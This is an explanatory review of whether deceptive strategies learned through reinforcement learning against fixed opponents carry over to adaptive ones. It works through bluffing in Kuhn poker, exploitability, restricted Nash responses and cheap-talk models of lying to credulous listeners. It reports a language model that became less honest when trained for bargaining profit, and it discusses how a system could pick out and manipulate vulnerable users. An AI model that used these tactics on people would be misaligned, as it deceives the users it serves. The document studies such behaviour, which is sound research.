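# Do deceptive strategies learned against fixed opponents work on opponents who adapt?

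## Deception, fixed opponents and exploitability: what the terms mean

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more. In a game or negotiation, the reward also depends on another player, and the simplest way to train is to keep that player unchanged throughout. Programs trained this way sometimes learn to mislead that player, but it is much less clear whether the same tricks work on others.

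In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to haggle over groceries. Buyer and seller each sent a price and a message every round, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid reached the ask. In one set-up, the learner played the buyer and knew the lowest price the seller would take. The seller was a fixed, untrained copy of the same model. Training moved the price in the buyer's favour by about 45% of the surplus (the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept). A second language model, acting as judge, also rated the trained buyer 0.35 points less honest on a scale from 0 to 4, although the buyer was rewarded only for profit, not for dishonesty. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the price gain in that test fell from 0.217 of the surplus to 0.012, so the gain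 depended on the messages. The gain carried over to more expensive goods, but this does not show that it would carry over to a different seller.

A bluffing strategy can fail quickly against a different listener. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, describes an agent built by hand, not trained, for a competition against a pool of human and AI opponents. In one of the games, a seller knows whether each product is good and the buyer hears only a recommendation. Arnold took the bluffing rate from theory, which has the seller recommend every good product and just enough bad ones that a buyer who hears "buy" is indifferent between buying and not buying. Suppose the price is 10, a good product is worth 14, a bad one is worth 4, and half are good. The seller can then recommend two out of every three bad products, because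 the recommended products are still worth 10 on average. That calculation assumes a buyer with no memory. Live buyers kept track, and after discovering a single bluff they bought less for the rest of the game, which lost the seller more than the bluff had gained. Arnold therefore capped bluffing in the opening rounds. But a seller that never bluffed did no better in replays of past games, so some of the deception was apparently still profitable.

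Which deceptive strategies does training against an unchanging opponent produce, then, and which of them still pay against opponents who change?

### Players and policies

A policy, or strategy, is a rule that determines a player's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation the player can observe. A fixed opponent is one whose policy does not change while the learner trains, such as a scripted bot, a random player, or a frozen copy of a trained model. An adaptive opponent changes its policy in response to the learner's, either by following a fixed learning rule or by searching for the policy that does best against the learner.

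A fixed opponent's rule for choosing moves doesn't change, but its moves can vary with what the other player does. A frozen language model, for example, can respond differently to a buyer who has just contradicted himself. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent partly against frozen earlier versions of itself. Those versions were fixed opponents even though they could adjust their play to the record of previous hands.

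A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins the others lose. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example, and at its equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time.

### What training against a fixed opponent rewards

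Once the opponent's policy is fixed, the opponent is no different from dice or weather as far as the learner is concerned. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, made use of this: with the other players held fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent problem, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. Write $\mu$ for the fixed opponent's policy and $u(\pi,\mu)$ for the learner's average payoff when it plays policy $\pi$. Training pushes the learner towards

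$$\max_{\pi}\; u(\pi,\mu).$$

That expression includes no opponent other than $\mu$. Two policies with the same score against $\mu$ count as equally good, even if one of them loses to every other opponent, and situations that never arise against $\mu$ don't affect the score.

Suppose the training opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The best response is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.1 per game (counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1). But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every game. The learner risks losing 1 per game to gain 0.1, and its training score reflects only the gain. Similarly, if a buyer's strategy is fixed and always accepts the claim that a car has had one owner, the seller's best response is to make that claim about every car, even when it is a lie.

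In practice, the learner may not reach the best response. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports on a card game in which one type of agent, trained only against a scripted player called Smart, won 29.9% of its games against Smart. The same type of agent trained against itself won 32.5%. The hypothesized reason is that a deterministic opponent keeps leading play through the same few parts of the game, so the learner sees too little of it. Fixed-opponent training is still used for language models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes bargaining models tuned against a single unchanging frontier model.

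### Exploitability

For two-player zero-sum games there is a standard measure of how much a policy leaves open to attack. Every such game has a value $v^*$, the average payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can hold it to. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - u(\pi, b(\pi)),$$

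where $b(\pi)$ is the opponent's best response to $\pi$. This is the policy's exploitability. (Many papers average it over the two seats at the table.) The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. Playing each move a third of the time has exploitability 0, and always playing paper has exploitability 1, the worst possible. An equilibrium policy always scores 0, so in these games it cannot lose on average to anyone.

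Exploitability measures how much a policy loses to the opponent best able to beat it, even if it never meets that opponent. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Ordinary match results, by contrast, can make a policy look safer than it is. They also trained an agent for Leduc poker, a small poker variant, that lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium player. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.4 per game, averaged over the seats, slightly more than a best response to a random player would win. The near-equilibrium player played safe and did not try to find the agent's particular weaknesses. So a policy that does reasonably well against a sound opponent may still lose heavily to one that looks for its weaknesses.

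With more players, the formula loses its first term. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that different equilibria can then have different values, so there is no single value to subtract from, and players who each follow their part of a different good equilibrium can all do badly. An equilibrium policy also gives no meaningful guarantee once the other players depart from equilibrium, according to *Securing Equal Share* (2024). In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) redefines exploitability as the most that any one player could gain by deviating from a given set of policies. This measures how far the whole group is from equilibrium, but it is little guide to how safe one player's policy is.

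Playing an equilibrium strategy can go badly even with only two players, if they share some interests. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) uses the example of the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple would each prefer a different evening out but would rather be together than apart. Both outings are equilibria, but if each partner sticks to a different one, they spend the evening alone. Similarly, in haggling, a buyer who cares only about hurting the seller can refuse every offer, which leaves both with nothing. This is the worst case for an honest seller and a lying one alike, provided neither sells below cost, so worst-case payoff can't be used to distinguish them.

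### The transfer gap, self-play and populations

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the transfer gap is usually the more useful measure. It is a policy's payoff against its training opponent minus its payoff against an opponent it did not train on, or $u(\pi,\mu)-u(\pi,\nu)$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\mu$ is the training opponent and $\nu$ is the new opponent.

The gap between a model's results against its training opponent and its results against other opponents can be large without any deception. In *TextCraft* (2026), a text-based strategy game for language models, one model lost its first four training games against a bot, won the next twenty, and then won only 23 of 80 games against a panel of eight other opponents. The same model trained against a more defensive bot won 63 of 80, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which opponent is used for training.

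A gap may also arise simply because the new opponent is a better player, so a fair test has to include a comparison policy that faces the same opponent. A trick can also fail against an opponent who isn't adapting. The lying agents in *Playing Along* (2026) could fool questioners who knew nothing about the subject, but questioners with prior knowledge caught the same lie without having to learn anything about the liar.

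Two common training methods are meant to close the gap. In self-play, the learner's opponent is its own current or earlier policy. In population-based training, as the term is used here, the learner faces a growing or varied set of opponents. Neither is guaranteed to work. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that naive self-play can end in policies that are as exploitable as possible, because each version learns to beat the last and the policies cycle. Lanctot and colleagues found that agents trained together also overfit to one another. Training against varied opponents seems to help, but not in every matchup. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which trained agents for a card game with hidden information, the method that kept mixing in several very different fixed opponents did best against all four kinds of outside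 opponent but came near the bottom when the trained agents played each other.

### Two things people call deception

A poker player who bets on a weak hand hides information. If she bluffs at the equilibrium rate, her opponent can know that rate exactly and still not know what cards she holds this time. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, don't count this as deception. They treat randomising only as a way to be unpredictable, and don't consider a player deceptive if she announces fixed odds and sticks to them.

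They do count it as deception to build up an expectation in order to betray it. Their example is the pool shark, who plays badly until somebody agrees to play for money and then plays well. This takes time and a victim who treats the past as a guide to the future. They define the deception bonus as the extra payoff over the best announced odds.

Other authors define deception more broadly. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists bluffing among the deceptive behaviours of AI systems, and uses the term to mean that a model exaggerates its knowledge, resources or confidence.

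Below, "deception" has the wider sense, which is more convenient for most of the evidence. It means behaviour that benefits a player by leading another player to act on a false expectation, whether or not the deception is consciously intended. This includes bluffing, which is acting as if one's hidden information were better than it is. It matters a lot whether a bluff is part of an equilibrium, because an equilibrium bluff misleads about a single hand and works even on an opponent who knows the odds, while a bluff overused to exploit one opponent's weakness works only as long as that opponent is wrong about the odds as well. The narrower sense of Ahmadi and colleagues applies where a player faces a predictable learner over many rounds, since announced odds are then the natural baseline for a trick.

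### Three kinds of target

"Does it work on opponents who adapt?" runs together cases that can have opposite answers.

A trick that works against a fixed policy keeps working at the same rate as long as the game stays the same. Getting caught does the deceiver no lasting harm unless the policy includes a response to detected deception.

An opponent with a fixed learning rule does change its play, but predictably. Ahmadi and colleagues study "count-based" learners, whose next move depends only on how often the other player has made each move so far. One such opponent plays whatever would have done best against those counts. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has mostly played rock can expect this opponent to play paper next, and can beat it with scissors. Playing scissors repeatedly shifts the counts, and the player has to plan for that, but the opponent's rule never changes to guard against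 deception. Formally, the rule is a fixed policy for the whole series of games. A player that trains on whole series therefore faces a single-agent problem again, and can learn when to deceive the opponent as well as how.

Adapting can even make an opponent easier to steer. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) simulated firms that choose how much to produce. One firm kept to a strategy that tied its rival's profit to its own, while the rival adjusted its own strategy in steps of 0.001 to raise its profit. The rival's profit rose, and these steps led it to cooperate, as the first firm's strategy was designed to make it do. The first firm did this without lying.

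An opponent that searches for a best response is a different matter. It studies the learner's policy and looks for whatever beats it, as Timbers and colleagues' exploiting program did to its targets. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is precisely what such a searcher can take if the search succeeds. Equilibrium bluffs survive it, while habits that relied on one opponent's gullibility become liabilities. (The searcher usually trains against a frozen copy of its target, so its own winning policy may be just as specialised.)

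If people resemble fixed policies or predictable learners, a system that learns to manipulate a simulated user (a model standing in for a human) could also manipulate real people who share the same weaknesses. If people instead search for the system's weaknesses, many of its tricks should stop working once people have enough experience with them, and the harm would fall mostly on those who encounter the system early or only once.

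## Bluffing against an opponent that never changes: a worked example in poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn published Kuhn poker in 1950, and researchers have more recently trained language models on it. The game is small enough to solve by hand but still allows bluffing. The deck has one Jack, one Queen and one King, ranked from lowest to highest. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means betting nothing. After a bet, the second player can call, which means matching the bet, or fold, which means giving up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check or can bet, and the first player must then call or fold the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot. A player therefore wins or loses two chips if somebody calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

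*Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) excludes moves that never do better than an alternative, such as calling with the Jack or folding the King. Five decisions remain. The first player chooses how often to bet the Jack (a bluff), how often to bet the King, and how often to call a bet with the Queen after checking. The second player chooses how often to call a bet with the Queen and how often to bluff with the Jack after a check.

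The first player has a family of equilibrium policies. She bets the Jack with some probability $a$ between 0 and 1/3, bets the King with probability $3a$, and always checks the Queen. If the second player bets after she checks the Queen, she calls with probability $a+1/3$. Betting the King three times as often as the Jack makes bluffing safe. When the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet, calling wins two chips a quarter of the time, when the first player has the Jack, and loses two otherwise. The average loss is one chip, the same as for folding. The second player has only one equilibrium policy, which calls with the Queen and bluffs with the Jack 1/3 of the time each. At equilibrium the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, because the second player sees her move before acting.

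### The opponent's calling rate decides everything

Let the learner be the first player, and let the opponent have a fixed policy that calls with the Queen with probability $c$. Suppose the learner holds the Jack. If it checks, it loses one chip whatever happens, since it has the lowest card and will fold to a bet. If it bets, the opponent is equally likely to hold the King, which always calls, or the Queen, which calls with probability $c$. The bet therefore earns

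$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12\big[(1-c)(+1)+c(-2)\big]=-\tfrac12-\tfrac32\,c .$$

This is better than −1 exactly when $c$ is less than 1/3. The learner should bluff with every Jack against an opponent who calls 32% of the time, and never bluff against one who calls 34% of the time. Against any fixed opponent, either always bluffing or never bluffing is at least as good as bluffing some of the time.

If $c$ is exactly 1/3, all bluffing rates earn the same. So training against a frozen equilibrium player doesn't teach a learner to bluff at an equilibrium rate. The learner could end up always bluffing or never bluffing and get the same training score. Bluffing at an equilibrium rate matters only when the opponent can respond to how often the learner bluffs.

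The learner's other two decisions work the same way. It should call with the Queen if the opponent bluffs with the Jack more than 1/3 of the time, and it should bet the King rather than check if the opponent calls with the Queen more often than he bluffs with the Jack. Hoehn and colleagues show that these boundaries divide the opponent's possible policies into six regions, each with a single best response that involves no randomising.

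### What constant bluffing gains and risks

The "folder" is a timid opponent that calls a bet only with the King and, after a check, bets only with the King. The learner always bets the King, and always checks the Queen and then calls a bet 2/3 of the time. Only its bluffing rate with the Jack varies. When that rate is 1/3, the learner plays the equilibrium policy with $a=1/3$.

There are six equally likely deals. If the learner always bluffs, it wins 1 chip with the Jack against the folder's Queen and loses 2 against the King. With the Queen, it wins 1 against the Jack and loses an average of 5/3 against the King (2 when it calls, 1 when it folds). With the King, it wins 1 against either card because the folder gives up. The total over the six deals is 1/3 of a chip, or 1/18 per hand. If the learner never bluffs, it loses 1 in both deals where it holds the Jack, so the total falls to −2/3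 and the average to −2/18.

The table also includes a "caller", who plays like the folder except that he calls every bet when he holds the Queen. The last column shows what the learner earns against whichever opponent policy is worst for it.

| Learner's bluffing rate | Against the folder | Against the caller | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −2/18 | +1/18 | −2/18 |
| 1/3 of the time | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
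| Always | +1/18 | −5/18 | −5/18 |

Always bluffing is the only one of these policies that makes money from the folder. Its transfer gap between the folder and a best response is 6/18, or a third of a chip per hand, and its exploitability is 4/18 (the game's value of −1/18 minus −5/18). The equilibrium policy earns the same against every opponent in the table. Never bluffing has no such gap because the folder is already a best response to it. If the learner bets only Kings, folding the Queen is correct, so folding it costs her chips only when the other player bluffs too much.

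A learner that trained to the end against the folder would reach the full best response, which always bluffs with the Jack and always folds the Queen to a bet. This policy earns 3/18 per hand instead of 1/18. It folds the Queen because the folder bets after a check only when she has the King, so calling with the Queen always loses. But an opponent who responded by calling with the Queen and bluffing with the Jack would reduce the policy's result to −9/18 per hand. The extra specialisation doubles both the gain over equilibrium play, from 2/18 to 4/18, and the exploitability, from 4/18 to 8/18.

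When the folder folds, she doesn't see the learner's card, so she misses much of the evidence that she should have called. She sees a bluff only when she holds the King, calls and finds a Jack, which happens in one hand out of six. The learner's betting frequency is another clue. When the folder holds the Queen, a learner that always bluffs bets every time, whereas the equilibrium policy with $a=1/3$ bets only two thirds of the time. A player who kept count would notice the difference fairly soon, but a fixed policy can't make use of it.

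### How many folders does a bluffer need?

Now suppose the learner meets many opponents and can't tell them apart. A share $q$ are folders and the rest are callers. On average, a Queen calls with probability $1-q$, so bluffing with every Jack is best when $1-q$ is below 1/3, or when $q$ is above 2/3. The table gives the same answer. Always bluffing earns $(6q-5)/18$ per hand and never bluffing earns $(1-3q)/18$, and these are equal at $q=2/3$, where both match the equilibrium payoff of −1/18. (To make an actual profit from the first seat, a constant bluffer needs more than 5/6 folders.)

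Calling every bet with the Queen is also the strongest possible punishment for this learner's constant bluffing. So if more than two thirds of the population are folders who never change, bluffing is profitable even if everyone else knows exactly what the learner does. The players who adapt protect themselves but don't make the learner stop. If folders make up less than two thirds, the best policy against this population of folders and callers is never to bluff with the Jack, so the callers protect the remaining folders too.

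This protection disappears if the learner can tell the two types apart. It can then bluff every folder and never bluff a caller, earning +1/18 per hand against both types, whatever the mix. If the others are perfect players instead of callers, the learner can play the equilibrium policy against them and still bluff every folder, so any share of folders makes some constant bluffing worthwhile. The same calculation applies to a language model that can recognise which users are vulnerable.

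Recognising an opponent who folds often takes time, though. Hoehn and colleagues tested how fast a first player could learn to exploit fixed opponents in Kuhn poker. Their better method estimated the opponent's two probabilities from the hands played so far, then switched to the best response. It took about 200 hands to get close to the maximum payoff against one opponent, and generally several hundred against others. A second method, which chose among ready-made strategies according to their results, was still not close after 900 hands. Even a rough estimate was useful, since switching after 50 hands gave close to the best total in matches of several lengths, up to 400 hands.

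They also found that a player learns about the opponent faster with some equilibrium policies than with others. The policies that bet the King most of the time, and therefore bluff with the Jack relatively often, did best during the learning phase. Bluffing reveals whether the opponent will fold, and bluffing at an equilibrium rate does not lower expected value as long as the rest of the policy is also at equilibrium.

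*L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tried to shorten this phase by training a starting policy that could specialise against a new opponent after a few updates, based on a few games against that opponent. To provide varied practice, a second process generated opponents that remained hard to exploit even after the starting policy had adapted. In tests on two poker games and a grid version of soccer, the trained policy adapted quickly to opponents with unfamiliar styles.

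### Restricted Nash response: planning for a model that may be wrong

A player who suspects that an opponent is a folder faces much the same problem as a player in a mixed population, because the policy has to cope whether the suspicion is right or wrong. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a method for this problem called restricted Nash response.

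The method starts with a model $\mu$ of the opponent and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. It then constructs a modified game. At the start of each hand, a hidden coin flip decides how the opponent plays: with probability $p$ he must follow the model, and with probability $1-p$ he may play anything. The learner can't see the result. Finally, an algorithm solves the modified game for an equilibrium, and the learner's half of that equilibrium is the restricted Nash response. In the notation used earlier, it maximises

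$$p\,u(\pi,\mu)+(1-p)\min_{\nu}u(\pi,\nu),$$

where $\nu$ is whatever the unrestricted opponent chooses. At $p=0$ the answer is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model. Intermediate values trade profit against the model for protection against everyone else.

Moving from the equilibrium policy to constant bluffing gains 2/18 against the Kuhn folder and loses 4/18 in the worst case. This is worthwhile when $2p$ exceeds $4(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 2/3, the same threshold as for the mixed population. Giving up calls with the Queen has the same ratio of loss to gain, so it becomes worthwhile at the same threshold. Below 2/3 the restricted Nash response is an equilibrium policy, and above it the learner exploits the folder fully. Intermediate bluffing rates are optimal only at exactly 2/3.

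Johanson and colleagues also proved that if a restricted Nash response has exploitability $\varepsilon$, no other policy with exploitability of $\varepsilon$ or less earns more against the model. The unrestricted part of the opponent holds the response to its worst case, $v^*-\varepsilon$, and any other policy within the same limit gets at least that much against that part. If the other policy also earned more against the model, it would score higher in the modified game, so the response wouldn't be optimal there.

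McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, had earlier suggested limiting the possible loss and then choosing the most profitable policy within that limit. According to Johanson and colleagues, computing such policies directly was infeasible even in moderately large games, and they had been applied only to rock-paper-scissors. Restricted Nash responses give the same kind of policy but need only an equilibrium solver, so Johanson and colleagues could use them in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game with fixed bet sizes.

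Their experiments there show how much a pure best response can lose against an opponent it was not built for. They built approximate best responses to seven poker programs, typically from five million observed hands each, and played every response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium player. Results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and always folding loses 750. The response built for A60, a very weak program, won 2,170 from it but lost to every other opponent, by between 305 and 701. The other six responses all lost to A60, although the near-equilibrium player beat it by 93. A best response can thus lose even to a weak player if that player's weaknesses differ from those of the opponent it was trained against.

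The researchers then computed restricted Nash responses, setting $p$ so that each response's exploitability was about 100 in a simplified version of the game. The response to A60 won 582 from A60, which was only about a quarter of the specialist's winnings but six times the near-equilibrium player's. Its worst result against any of the others was a loss of 45. Averaged over all eight opponents, it won 78 per hand, while the near-equilibrium player won 56 and the pure specialist lost 142. In Hold'em, giving up a little profit against the model often removed a large part of the exploitability. This trade-off was much more favourable than in Kuhn poker, where each unit of extra profit from the folder adds two units of exploitability.

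The method also helped against opponents outside the training set. Johanson and colleagues built a player that switched among four counter-strategies depending on its results, and tested it in 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs unrelated to those four. It won more from these programs than the near-equilibrium player did when the counter-strategies were restricted Nash responses, but did poorly when they were pure best responses. The gain seems to come from exploiting weaknesses that different programs share, since the penalty for exploitability discourages relying on a single opponent's quirks.

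Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, applied a similar idea to simulated robots, where two agents control different parts of one body and try to move it in opposite directions. Their learner adapted to a model of its current opponent, but a penalty kept the model close to a varied set of previously trained opponents. While the learner adapted, they trained a second opponent to exploit it. The learner adapted to its current opponent and exploitability stayed low, but only as measured by that one trained exploiter, which is weaker evidence than a calculated worst case.

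### Safe exploitation: risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response accepts some risk from the first hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, instead asked when a player can exploit an opponent over a series of hands and still guarantee at least the game's value on average. Their answer depends on "gifts", which an opponent gives by playing a strategy that isn't a best response to some equilibrium policy of the learner, so he loses something even if the learner takes no risk. The learner can later risk those winnings to exploit him.

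*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the accounting. The learner begins with a balance of zero and plays an equilibrium policy. After each hand, it uses the opponent's card and moves to calculate what it would have earned, on average, against the most damaging opponent who could have played that way. It adds this amount, minus the game's value, to the balance. On the next hand, it can use any policy whose exploitability is no larger than the balance. A risky policy that does badly reduces the balance, but never below zero, which secures the guarantee.

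Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms differ mainly in when they risk the expected winnings they have accumulated. On every hand, "Risk what you've won in expectation" chooses the most profitable policy that risks no more than the current total. Another algorithm plays an equilibrium until the total covers the full exploitability of a best response, and a third saves the winnings for the end of the match. Jeary and Turrini adapted all three for large games, where only an approximate equilibrium is available, by guaranteeing the starting policy's worst case instead of the exact value of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also bases a revised safety standard on the fact that a policy can be exploitable even if it isn't designed to exploit anyone.

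Jeary and Turrini's tests included a trap opponent that played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response for the remaining 900. In a version of Kuhn poker with four bet sizes, a near-equilibrium policy lost an average of 0.018 per hand to this opponent, while the algorithm that uses its gifts continually won 0.002. Against an opponent that stayed random throughout, the same algorithm raised the average from 0.24 to 0.58. Saving the gifts for the end lost 0.029 per hand against the trap opponent, which was worse than not trying to exploit it but still well above the guaranteed floor of −0.056.

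Safe exploitation doesn't help against the Kuhn folder, however. At equilibrium the second player is indifferent between calling and folding with the Queen, and between bluffing and checking with the Jack. The folder always chooses the timid option, but she loses nothing by this against any equilibrium policy, so she gives no gifts. The balance therefore stays at zero, and the learner can never bluff her more often than an equilibrium permits. To exploit her timidity alone, a player has to risk being caught. If she also made outright blunders, such as calling with the Jack, the learner could use those gifts to do some extra bluffing safely.

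### AlphaExploitem: training on many fixed opponents at once

AlphaExploitem, the agent that Murgoci and colleagues trained partly against frozen copies of itself, comes with no such guarantee. It is meant to recognise and exploit weak opponents and to play soundly against strong ones. It reads a record of every completed hand against the current opponent, including any cards that were revealed. It also trained against simple players with fixed habits, seven in Kuhn poker and eight in Leduc poker. One of the Kuhn players, which the researchers call a "nit", is identical to the folder described above.

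The comparison agent trained only against a league of its own past versions and couldn't read earlier hands. Against the fixed players from training, AlphaExploitem won about 0.38 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand in Kuhn poker, compared with about 0.03 for the league-only agent. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.0, compared with 0.5. The Kuhn comparison somewhat overstates AlphaExploitem's advantage, because the league-only agent won less than the 0.08 an equilibrium policy would have won from the same players. But AlphaExploitem still won far more than an equilibrium policy would have, and came close to the maximum of about 0.41, the average for perfect best responses to the seven players.

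Most of the Kuhn gain came from telling opponents apart. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands from the trained agent, its winnings fell from 0.38 to 0.09 in Kuhn poker and from 1.10 to 0.54 in Leduc. This fits the calculation for mixed populations, where a learner that can't identify the folders has to use one bluffing rate against everyone.

The skill also carried over to fixed players that the agent hadn't trained against. In Leduc, the agent won 1.16 per hand against twelve such players, while an equilibrium policy won 0.53. In Kuhn poker, the agent won 0.10 and the equilibrium policy won 0.04, where the maximum was about 0.20. So training against a varied set of fixed opponents can produce a general ability to find and exploit weaknesses. If the opponents are people, that is more worrying than a trick that works on only one of them.

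Murgoci and colleagues give no exploitability figure for the agent, so we don't know how exploitable this made it. They report its results against a single equilibrium policy, and in Leduc it came close to breaking even. Such a result is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit, as Timbers and colleagues found with their own Leduc agent. In Kuhn poker, a first player who always bluffs with a Jack gets exactly the game's value against an equilibrium opponent, despite an exploitability of 4/18.

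The test opponents also never responded to what AlphaExploitem did. One of the unfamiliar Kuhn players switched between two styles, but it did so every 50 hands regardless of how AlphaExploitem played. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure performance against changing opponents, although some of the agent's training partners could adapt. An opponent who folded for 50 hands to invite bluffs and then started calling would be a much harder test, similar to the trap that Jeary and Turrini set for their algorithms.

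## Theory of lying to credulous listeners and predictable learners

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that, unlike a poker bluff, carry no direct penalty and don't commit the sender to anything. In theory, such messages can't mislead a fully rational listener on average, because at equilibrium her beliefs about the sender's policy are correct. When she hears a message, she considers every situation in which this sender would send it and acts on the average. She can be wrong in a particular case, but her errors cancel out overall.

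If the two players' interests are directly opposed, messages that don't themselves affect payoffs carry no information. Crawford (2019) explains in *Deceived while Rational?* that a listener who learned something useful would raise her own payoff and so lower the sender's, which gives the sender a reason to make the message uninformative. If their interests partly overlap, a little information can get through. Suppose an analyst knows a share's quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The investor wants to pick the true number, and the analyst wants her to pick one higher. In the most informative equilibrium, the analyst reveals only whether the quality is 1 or better than 1, and the investor responds to "better" by picking 3 or 4. If the analyst wants her to pick two higher, she learns nothing from him and always picks 3.

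Systematic deception cannot occur in this theory. The models below make it possible by assuming that some players interpret what others say or do in a simpler way.

### Crawford's model: simple and sophisticated players

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) uses D-Day as its main example. The Allies set up a dummy army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, then landed in Normandy. It is odd that the Germans trusted a signal that an enemy could fake so easily. It is also odd that the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't fake an attack on Normandy and land at Calais, which was the better target.

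In Crawford's model, each side comes from a population of simple and sophisticated players. Simple players start from the literal meaning of the message and reason a few steps from there. Some simple receivers believe the message, and others assume it is a lie and invert it. Simple senders all attack Calais, the bigger prize, because they expect to fool the receiver. Those who expect to be believed say they will attack Normandy, while those who expect the receiver to invert the message say Calais. Sophisticated players know how common each type is and best-respond to the whole population.

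Suppose attacking an undefended Calais is worth 3 to the Allies, attacking an undefended Normandy is worth 2, and attacking a defended place is worth nothing. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. Without messages, the Allies earn 1.2 on average at equilibrium. Suppose also that out of every ten German commanders, four are believers, three inverters and three sophisticated, and that the sophisticated ones always defend Calais. The table gives the payoff of each plan for a sophisticated Allied commander.

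| Plan | Against believers | Against inverters | Against sophisticated Germans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Calais, attack Normandy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Name Normandy, attack Calais | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Name Normandy, attack Normandy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Name Calais, attack Calais | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 |

The historical plan, to name Calais and attack Normandy, is the best one. A sophisticated German always defends Calais, even though he knows the plan is possible. Suppose the Allied population has the same mix, so that out of ten commanders four name Normandy and attack Calais, three name Calais and attack Calais, and three are sophisticated and name Calais but attack Normandy. A German who hears "Normandy" knows the attack is coming at Calais. If he hears "Calais", the two places are equally likely, and he defends Calais because losing it would be worse. So the feint fools him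 every time he meets a sophisticated opponent, although he has the odds right. He still loses only 0.6 on average, half of what he would lose if everyone were sophisticated, because the simple commanders always attack Calais, where he is waiting.

With the same numbers, the feint would stop fooling sophisticated Germans if sophisticated senders were more than one and a half times as common as simple senders who name Calais. A sophisticated German who heard "Calais" would then defend Normandy. When sophisticated players are common on both sides, Crawford finds that the equilibrium has the same outcome as a game without messages. If there were fewer than half as many sophisticated Germans as believers, the Allies would do better to name Normandy and attack Calais. Sophisticated Germans would defend Calais, so the lie would fool only the believers. Crawford's 2003 paper also has equilibria in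 which rational players exploit the simple ones but are not fooled themselves.

So a sophisticated listener can fall for a clever sender's lie if simple senders are common enough that guarding against clever ones isn't worthwhile.

### Inflated claims and the people who believe them

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a sender who talks to many listeners at once, such as an analyst who publishes a forecast. The analyst knows that a share is worth $x$ and wants the market, on average, to act as if it were worth $x+b$. A fraction $\alpha$ of investors take the forecast literally. The rest are strategic and work out what the analyst must know. In the simplest version of the model, the analyst's equilibrium claim is

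$$m = x+\frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

The share is worth 50, but the analyst wants the market to act on 56. If 30% of investors are naive, he claims that it is worth 70. The naive investors act on 70, while the strategic ones subtract 20 and act on the true value. The average is then the 56 he wanted, even though most investors correctly discount his claim.

If the naive share falls to 10%, he claims 110. The market average is still 56, but each naive investor's error triples from 20 to 60. In this version, the harm from an error is proportional to its square, so the total harm to the market also triples, even though only a third as many people believe the analyst. Teaching some listeners to discount his claims increases the harm to those who don't learn, without reducing his success.

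In Kuhn poker, by contrast, players who call can protect players who fold, because a bluffer who can't tell them apart has to bluff both at the same rate. The analyst doesn't face this trade-off, because strategic investors interpret his forecast correctly however inflated it is. He can exaggerate until the naive investors move the average to where he wants it.

The result depends on strong assumptions: the analyst cares only about the average response, the scale has no upper limit, and naive investors believe even absurd numbers. If the scale has a top, the message can reveal the true value only up to some threshold. Kartik and colleagues also consider a single listener who might be naive. The sender then exaggerates so much that a naive listener would go further than even the sender wants, which stops him from exaggerating more. The listener doesn't have to be naive, as long as the sender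 thinks she might be.

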